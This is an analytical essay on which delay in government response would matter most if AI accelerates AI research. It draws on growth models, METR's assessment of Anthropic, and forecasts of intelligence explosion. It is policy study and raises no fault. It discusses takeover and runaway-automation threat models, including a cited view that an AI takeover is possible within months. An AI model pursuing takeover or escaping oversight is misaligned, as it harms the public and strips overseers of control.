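# Which delay in government response would matter most if AI speeds up AI research

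## The four delays and what it means for one of them to bind

AI research automation means that AI systems build better AI by writing the code, running the experiments and choosing what to try next. AI already does a good deal of this. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. People there still mostly chose which problems to work on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader measure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

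These numbers are worth watching because of a feedback loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Software improvements can speed up research almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold it back: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time however many researchers there are (a large training run can last three months or more). They call the evidence mixed but think the loop could overcome all four, and in one of their calculations the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full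 automation.

If AI speeds up AI research, governments would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this asymmetric acceleration, meaning that technology speeds up while human thought and institutional schedules do not. In its thought experiment, everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during a century of ordinary technological change. A government in that position could respond sensibly and still respond too late. What is worth preparing now depends partly on what would make the response late.

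### Following one order through four lags

Recognition lag is the time from a change happening to the responsible officials accepting that it has happened. Decision lag runs from that acceptance to an authoritative choice of what to do. Implementation lag runs from that choice until people with the powers, staff and tools have carried it out. Effect lag runs from then until the measure changes the danger it was meant to reduce. The division comes from the economics of stabilisation policy, which tries to smooth out booms and recessions. Friedman (1948), in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, separated the delays before recognition, before action and before effect. Textbooks such as OpenStax's *30.6 Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* now split the delay before action into passing a law and putting it into practice.

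Suppose that in January a leading AI company lets its systems choose and run most of its experiments. Its models begin to improve several times faster than before, and the government eventually orders the company to pause its automated research.

At first, nobody outside the company may notice the change. The new models are in internal deployment (the company uses them for its own work), and much of the data that would reveal the change exists only inside such companies, as Chan and colleagues point out. Some engineers know in January. In March, an employee tells a government agency, whose analysts ask for figures and argue about what they mean. The recognition lag ends when the officials who could act accept that the change is real, which may be long after someone at the agency has written a correct memo about it.

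Next, officials have to choose a response. Some would prefer a reporting duty to a pause, and the company warns that a pause will hand the lead to a rival. Even officials who agree on a pause have to settle its terms. Anthropic notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about AI-driven robots, counts a response as substantive only when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates funding or delivers material support. By that standard, a minister's speech about the dangers of automated research would not end the decision lag.

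An agency then needs the legal power to issue and enforce an order. In the United States, a general power to block unsafe models was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation in September, and two months later Anthropic's chief executive was still setting out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The agency also needs staff who can tell a research run from ordinary customer traffic in a data centre, and a way to check that the research has stopped, which is when the implementation lag ends.

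The order may not end the danger, because the model that the company trained earlier still exists, its staff remember the methods, and its rivals are still working. The length of the effect lag depends on the order's aim. If the aim was to keep this one company from training a stronger model, the order achieves it the same day, but if it was to lower the risk that people lose control of such systems anywhere, that happens only once safety researchers have made good use of the pause or the other developers have stopped too.

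### Adding the delays together

The simplest model treats the four lags as stages in a row:

T = recognition + decision + implementation + effect

The total delay, T, is compared with the response window, W, which is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which a given measure no longer works. A measure works only once it reduces the danger, so one that needs two months to do so must be in place two months before the window closes. The response is in time if T is no greater than W.

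T and W must also start from the same date. Suppose the change happens in January and the first usable warning gets out in March. Recognition lag starts in January but W starts in March, so the two months between them must be subtracted from T before comparing it with W. The rest of this section assumes that the warning arrives at the same time as the change.

If the lags simply add, saving a day in any one of them helps equally. That seems wrong for a technology that keeps accelerating, because decisions and their execution come after recognition, when capability is growing faster. A month lost at those later stages would seem to do more harm than a month lost at the start.

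Shortening an early delay by a month helps as much as shortening a late one, as a stylised curve shows. Suppose capability t months after the change is 20/(20 − t), so that it starts at 1 and grows ever faster. (Chan and colleagues' equations give a curve of this general type when the growth of the research workforce outruns diminishing returns; the number 20 is arbitrary.) Suppose also that the total delay is 15 months, of which recognition takes the first four. Capability rises only from 1.18 to 1.25 during the fourth month, but removing that month from recognition brings every later stage forward. The response then takes effect after 14 months instead of 15, when capability is 3.3 instead of 4. Taking a month out of the effect lag has the same result, because either way the response arrives before the last and steepest month of the curve. Whatever the curve's shape, capability when the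 response takes effect depends only on the total delay, and so does the harm that has built up by then.

A single government response passes through four stages in turn, so an hour saved at any stage, even the shortest, brings the response forward by an hour. The longest delay is therefore not necessarily the one that matters. The word "bottleneck" can mislead here because it describes work that arrives continuously, where the slowest stage limits output and speeding up the others achieves little. For example, Anthropic reports that when Claude began to produce more code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

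A fixed deadline does mean that saving time helps only if it brings the total delay within the window. With a delay of 15 months and a window of 12, saving two months still leaves the response late, while saving three makes it on time. But nobody will know W to the month, so in practice each month saved adds some chance of responding in time, and adds the same chance whichever lag is shortened.

### What can break the tie

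The binding delay is the one where a given amount of effort to shorten it would do the most to bring the government's response inside the window. No delay would bind if all four were equally easy to shorten and did not affect each other. Five things can make one bind.

A lag may exceed the window by itself. If a defence takes 14 months to work after everything is in place, and the window is 12 months, it would be two months late even if recognition and the decision were instant. This test uses the shortest lag that serious effort could achieve, since the present lag may include a good deal of avoidable waiting.

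A delay may also never end. Officials may go on doubting the evidence, or a legislature may stay deadlocked, and an average delay in months doesn't capture that possibility. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of getting through recognition, decision, implementation and effect are 90%, 40%, 80% and 90%, each given that the stage before it has succeeded. The chance that a response ever works is then about 26%. Raising the chance of a decision by ten percentage points increases this to 32%, while raising the chance of recognition by ten increases it only to 29%. Liu warns of a related measurement problem: an authority can respond quickly to the deployments it sees and still lag badly if reporting covers only a small share of all deployments, because the recognition lag continues for the rest.

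The third consideration is the downside of shortening a delay, which includes mistakes as well as money spent and political effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Cutting a month from deliberation may therefore be worse overall than cutting a month from the hiring of inspectors, even if it takes less money.

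Governments can also get through some of the delay before the warning comes. Friedman pointed out that a government that settles in advance which tax rates it will change in a slump has nothing left to decide when the slump arrives, though it must still notify taxpayers and tax offices and have the forms printed. Payments that rise automatically with unemployment have no recognition lag. Friedman observed that accurate forecasting could even make that lag negative, but he advised against relying on it because of forecasters' record. For automated AI research, the equivalent of an automatic payment is a trigger, an observable condition agreed in advance that sets off a stated action. Legislatures can also grant powers, and agencies can recruit staff, before they are needed. Chan and colleagues think policy could keep up only if governments prepared measures in advance and activated them as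 evidence emerged. Two lags that both last three months today may therefore delay an emergency response by very different amounts. A government can spend three months drafting an order this year, but it can't spend three months waiting to see whether a particular future model behaves dangerously until somebody has trained that model.

Lastly, one lag can lengthen another. Each month lost before a halt might add half a month to the halt's effect lag, perhaps because copies and methods spread in the meantime. If so, cutting the recognition lag by a month would shorten the total by a month and a half, while cutting the effect lag by a month would shorten it by only one month. Rushing can also lengthen a later lag, since an order that officials write in a week may then spend six months in court.

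Adding the delays together is also a simplification. Liu stresses that governance lags often occur in sequence but don't have to. For example, an agency can hire inspectors while politicians are still arguing about whether to use them. When two stages overlap completely, only the longer one affects the total delay, so shortening the other saves no time.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how the tests interact. A government is considering a halt, and the window is 12 months. Costs combine money and political effort in arbitrary units.

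| Lag | Present length (months) | Shortest achievable (months) | Cost per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Decision | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Implementation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Effect | 2 | 2 | cannot be shortened |

The total is 15 months, three months too long. Decision is the longest lag, but cutting it from six months to four takes 20 units and still leaves a 13-month response, which misses the window. Six units used on recognition, perhaps through mandatory reporting by companies, save three months and bring the total to 12. The same six units used on implementation save only two months and leave the response a month late. Recognition binds here, although it is shorter than decision, because it takes few units to shorten and can be shortened by enough to meet the window.

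If the window shrinks to five months and nothing else changes, the measures in the table are no longer enough. However much is spent on them, they can only cut the total to 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 8 months. The largest remaining lag is decision, at four months. If the government had agreed on a trigger beforehand, and confirming it took half a month, the total would fall to four and a half months, inside the window. The shorter window has therefore made decision the binding lag.

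Overlap between the lags changes the answer again. With the original lengths and the 12-month window, if the agency builds its powers and staff during the six months of deliberation, implementation adds nothing to the total, which becomes 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 months. The response is then in time, although none of the lags is shorter. The agency does risk paying for capacity that the government decides not to use.

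### Different responses, different lags

These calculations require specifying the response first, because delays differ between policy tools. Friedman made this point about economic policy. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, but this probably takes longer than other tools to affect the economy. Public spending takes the longest to change, but then affects employment almost immediately. Friedman suggested, as a first approximation, that tools that are quicker to use take longer to work, although he had limited confidence in this pattern.

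The proposals for AI differ at least as much. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents involving their most advanced models within 72 hours, and to say whether internal use was involved. Once such a rule is in force, information arrives in days. But a report reduces danger only indirectly, by shortening the recognition lag of a later response, so the effect lag of a reporting rule, strictly counted, includes all the time that later response takes.

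How long a halt takes to implement depends largely on how many developers it covers. Anthropic thinks a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, thinks the threat of legal action alone may be enough to enforce a domestic halt today. An international halt would be harder to enforce because, according to IFP, the technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips is immature, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts. Without that technology, governments would need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. "A halt" therefore covers at least two measures whose implementation lags could differ by years.

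Defence programmes, such as stockpiling respirators, building systems to detect new pathogens and repairing insecure software, do some good even if AI progress never accelerates, which ought to make the decision to start them easier. But they take a long time to build, and defences against biological threats are also slow to take effect. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to recipients one by one. Defences may have a later deadline than a halt, because they have to work before attackers can get hold of a dangerous model, whereas a halt has to work before a company trains it. IFP argues that restricting the leading American models would reduce the risk only temporarily, because Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights, the numbers that make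 up a trained model, anyone may download) trail them by around eight months.

So two people can agree on the facts and still name different binding delays, if one is thinking of a halt and the other of vaccines.

### Reading a ranking from recommendations

Few authors rank the four delays. Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities: seeing what is happening inside the companies, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt. The first corresponds roughly to recognition, the second to decision and implementation, and the third to effect, but Chan and colleagues do not say which should come first if money or attention ran short. IFP finds that the US government lacks the institutions to follow technical developments, advise leaders on a response or coordinate its execution. These gaps cover three of the four delays. Liu matches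 each proposed measure to a lag, but for robots and the labour market, and Liu's distributive lag is the delay before help reaches affected workers, which is narrower than effect lag. Any claim that an author considers one delay decisive is therefore mostly an inference from what that author recommends.

Such reconstructions can go wrong, because people recommend what they think they can get. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei complains that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act, and asks for a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. That reads like an argument that the delays in decision and implementation matter most. For years before, Amodei's company had campaigned mainly for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs, so a reader might have inferred that the company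 saw recognition as the main problem. But Amodei writes in the essay that those measures were meant partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future", and that they had felt like all that was possible.

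## How much time governments would have

In the worked example above, shortening the window from 12 months to five changed which delay was binding, so ranking the delays requires at least a rough estimate of the real window. Nobody knows how long it will be. It depends on whether AI research keeps speeding up once AI does most of it, and on how far the speed-up has gone by the time a government gets a usable warning.

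### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

The feedback loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists compare the two with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is 1.5, the quality of a field's software doubles one and a half times for each doubling of research effort. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, each doubling of software quality in effect doubles the workforce, and so doubles research effort again.

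If r is below 1, the extra effort is too small to keep up with the harder problems, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which must happen eventually because computing has physical limits.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research to reach central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But Ho and Whitfill's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, the data are therefore compatible with a feedback loop that fades.

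To turn r into a timetable, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software quality, λ is how strongly extra research labour speeds up discovery, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, c is a constant, and r is the ratio λ/β. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double training efficiency. At this rate, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

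Most of that acceleration comes late, as the same equation shows when it is solved for other dates:

| Months after full automation | Pace of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.8 |
| 17 | 10 |

The pace doubles after about nine and a half months. A government that treated the doubling as its first warning would have seven and a half months before the pace reached ten times its starting level, instead of the 17 months it would have from the start.

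The result is sensitive to r. With β held at 1.01, the tenfold point comes at about two and a half years if r is 1.2 and at under nine months if r is 1.9.

The calculation starts when AI can do all AI research, but gives no date for that. It also assumes that progress is then still at today's pace, that software twice as good is worth twice as many researchers, that r stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. Chan and colleagues explain why the historical estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew quickly in the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which would make them too low. Economists have checked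 this kind of equation only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### What a delay costs on the present trend

AI capabilities are already growing quickly, whether or not AI's contribution to AI research ever leads to runaway growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

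On this trend, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about two working weeks after six months and nearly seven after a year. By the end of the 15-month response in the worked example, models would have 18 times the time horizon of those that prompted it.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks and for their failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% error in the doubling time would put a year's growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold.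 METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the trend, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this affects the interpretation of past progress more than the conversion above, as long as the steady relationship holds for much longer tasks.

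A more serious limitation is that the trend describes tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such design tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI sees a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

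AI also seems to perform much worse inside the companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that what AI can do in practice rises less than tenfold during a year's delay.

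### Cotra's extrapolation

The case that governments would have very little time starts from the speed-up that has already happened. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, builds on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

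Cotra first estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

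Better models speed up the researchers further, so the next models arrive sooner. Cotra writes that if this compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Several of these steps could fail. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli first largely endorses METR's findings, then doubts that computing power for experiments stayed on trend. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that after accounting for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, whereas METR guessed around 80%.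 This affects the window because a company can shift chips to experiments only until it has none left in other uses. After that, growth in experimental computing power depends on how fast the company can get more chips.

The reported twelvefold speed-up is also weak evidence. It comes from informal polls in which staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This figure is far below tenfold, though it probably understates the total because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers.

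Whether the acceleration compounds is a separate question from how large it is now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three steps. Better models have added research labour much faster than Davidson expected. More labour has produced more research without an obvious shortage of computing power so far, which counts against the strongest claims that chips are the limit, though a shortage could still come later. A given amount of research seems to produce slightly more progress than Davidson had thought. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". Davidson and Tadepalli conflict most directly over the second step. Davidson assumes that only labour has accelerated. If experimental computing power accelerated as well, the past year gives little evidence that research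 can speed up without it.

Automated AI research might not lead to superintelligence, even if every earlier step holds. A system could outdo every human AI researcher and still lack the data to master work in other fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment has no bearing on this.

### Frictions inside the loop

The four frictions from the previous section are the main reasons to expect a longer window than these calculations give. The estimates of r already include one of them, diminishing returns, but not the other three.

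Experiments may need more computing power as models grow. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone probably cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle which effect is stronger.

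Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. The same approach suits AI research, because AI systems can test a change to a model and measure the result. Biology, however, often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore improve very quickly at building AI while some of the dangers that governments worry about develop more slowly.

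Tasks that AI can't automate limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster. If people did 30%, it could go only about three times faster. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model in which fast enough automation overcomes such limits, but that model also covers automated hardware research, and there is little evidence about which tasks people will still have to do.

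If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, as much progress would happen during a three-month training run as now happens in two and a half years. The acceleration could continue only if companies shortened their runs or kept improving models they had already trained. They already do some of both, but nobody knows how much further they can take either.

### If the loop does not close

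Some sceptics don't expect any of this to lead to a runaway process. In September 2026, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does, on which the most autonomous level still stood at 0%. Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating the whole research process, and that even full automation would not guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need people, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to write down.

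Coding may be a poor guide, because AI research produces better AI, whereas better coding tools do not improve themselves in the same way. Still, the argument explains how individual researchers could report enormous gains while the whole company speeds up much less. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with its rivals' even though its internal models were probably weaker, which is hard to explain if internal AI now determines which company leads.

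If the sceptics are right, governments have years, and few of the four delays would use up that time by themselves. A legislature could hold hearings, pass a law and amend it after seeing how it worked. Deciding quickly would bring less benefit, so the mistakes that come with haste would matter more in comparison. Agreeing on triggers beforehand would be more a convenience than a necessity, and slow measures such as building up defences would have time to work. The delay that matters most would then mostly be whichever is easiest to shorten, or one that never ends. Narayanan does want some regulation, and considers a closed loop of AI research without people a better target for it than computing-power thresholds. On the sceptics' view, governments have time to write such a rule before anyone could build that loop.

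Governments could still be short of time even without a runaway loop. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerates further. During a 15-month government response, AI would then advance as much as it would in two and a half to nearly four years at today's pace.

### Three windows

Informed forecasts differ by years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, the highest chance any of these forecasters gave to that happening before 2029 was 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and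 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic plausibly reaches near-full automation at the end of 2027. Adding Chan and colleagues' 17 months to that date gives a tenfold pace in the spring of 2029.

The sections that follow use three windows. They are illustrative round lengths, without probabilities attached.

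| Illustrative window | Conditions that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Several years | People, chips or data hold the loop back, and progress stays near today's pace or a few times faster |
| About a year | The warning comes around full automation, r is near its central estimates, and the measure must work before progress is about three times as fast as today |
| A few months | The present speed-up compounds as in Cotra's extrapolation, or the loop is already well under way when the warning comes |

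The window in the middle row deserves the most planning. It doesn't require an exceptional value of r, and a government that prepared for it would waste little if it turned out to have more time. But the shortest window is hard to dismiss, because Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses to argue for caution, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The last two rows can also describe the same technology. On Chan and colleagues' central numbers, progress reaches five times today's pace about 15 months after full automation. A government with a usable warning on the first day of full automation has those 15 months to get a measure working before progress reaches that pace, while one that waits until progress has visibly doubled has less than six months.

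## The case for recognition lag: the evidence is private and hard to read

A government can use the 15 months between full automation and a fivefold pace only if it knows that full automation has happened. The people who would know first work for the AI companies, which hold the data on how fast the research is going and choose how much of it to publish. Even if a company showed officials everything, they might not be able to interpret it. This case for recognition as the binding lag is a reconstruction, since nobody cited below ranks the four lags this way.

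*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments could be caught out by an enormous acceleration in AI research that happens in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside them. The report comes from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants disagreed widely about how likely such an acceleration was, but broadly agreed that it was possible.

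Acceleration would also become harder to detect as it progressed. Companies' internal models could pull further ahead of the ones the public can use. AI-run research would probably produce less that people can read and leave them less time to read it, so even a company's own researchers would understand less of it.

### The figures companies publish

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of AI research mainly by what companies chose to publish. The most quoted figure is that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain, though others at METR disagree. If today's lines of code are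 as good as the old ones and no wordier, coding agents alone more than double researchers' output in all of Kwa's economic models.

Surveys give different numbers again. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value and speed of their work, and the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects speed to overstate value, and has tentative reasons to doubt that the reported gains are that large. Anthropic has also reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines what that could mean. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood Research thought a gain of that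 kind very unlikely.

In mid-2026, an official who wanted to know how much AI was helping researchers could have found figures of 1.4, 2, 3, 4 and 8. All of these may have been reported honestly, because they measured different things.

Nobody outside had checked most of these figures either. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, and that the speedup its models achieved on training code had grown from about three times to about 52 times within a year. Tom's Hardware pointed out that these figures were self-reported, unaudited, and published days after the company had filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has reasons to look both advanced and safe, so an outsider can't easily tell whether to adjust its numbers up or down.

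Independent analysts have little data to work with. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside study of the large jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, considers two explanations other than a real acceleration. Anthropic may have used more computing power than usual, in which case later models might fall back to a slower pace, or it may have tuned the model to its own benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was. The study could not distinguish these explanations from a real acceleration, partly because there was no reliable public estimate of the model's computing power, a figure Anthropic presumably had.

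### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access to the evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

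The public part of the assessment rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the ratio is 1.4.

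| Version of the analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | Time needed for a year of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 11 months |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 9 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 6 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4 months |

An official could reasonably ignore the first row, but the last would mean an emergency. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

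METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

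Readers can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are also missing.

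Anthropic said the removed information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and it makes the problem hard to solve, because the best evidence about why a company's research has accelerated often describes what its rivals would need to copy. Even a company that sincerely wants the public to know how fast it is moving would have a reason to withhold the evidence METR used to judge its speed.

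METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised the redactions. Depending on Anthropic for access puts METR in a weak position as an inspector, even if it is honest.

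Publishing all the evidence would still not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. If the people who built the models and the people who spent eleven weeks studying them could not agree on one reading, a civil servant with the same files would probably need a lot of time to interpret them.

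### A factor of 2, in public and in private

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are supposed to warn people before automated research becomes dangerous. METR reviewed two of them, and both reviews show how easily a company can miss a sign of acceleration or describe it unclearly.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed to show much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had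 appeared since the report. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

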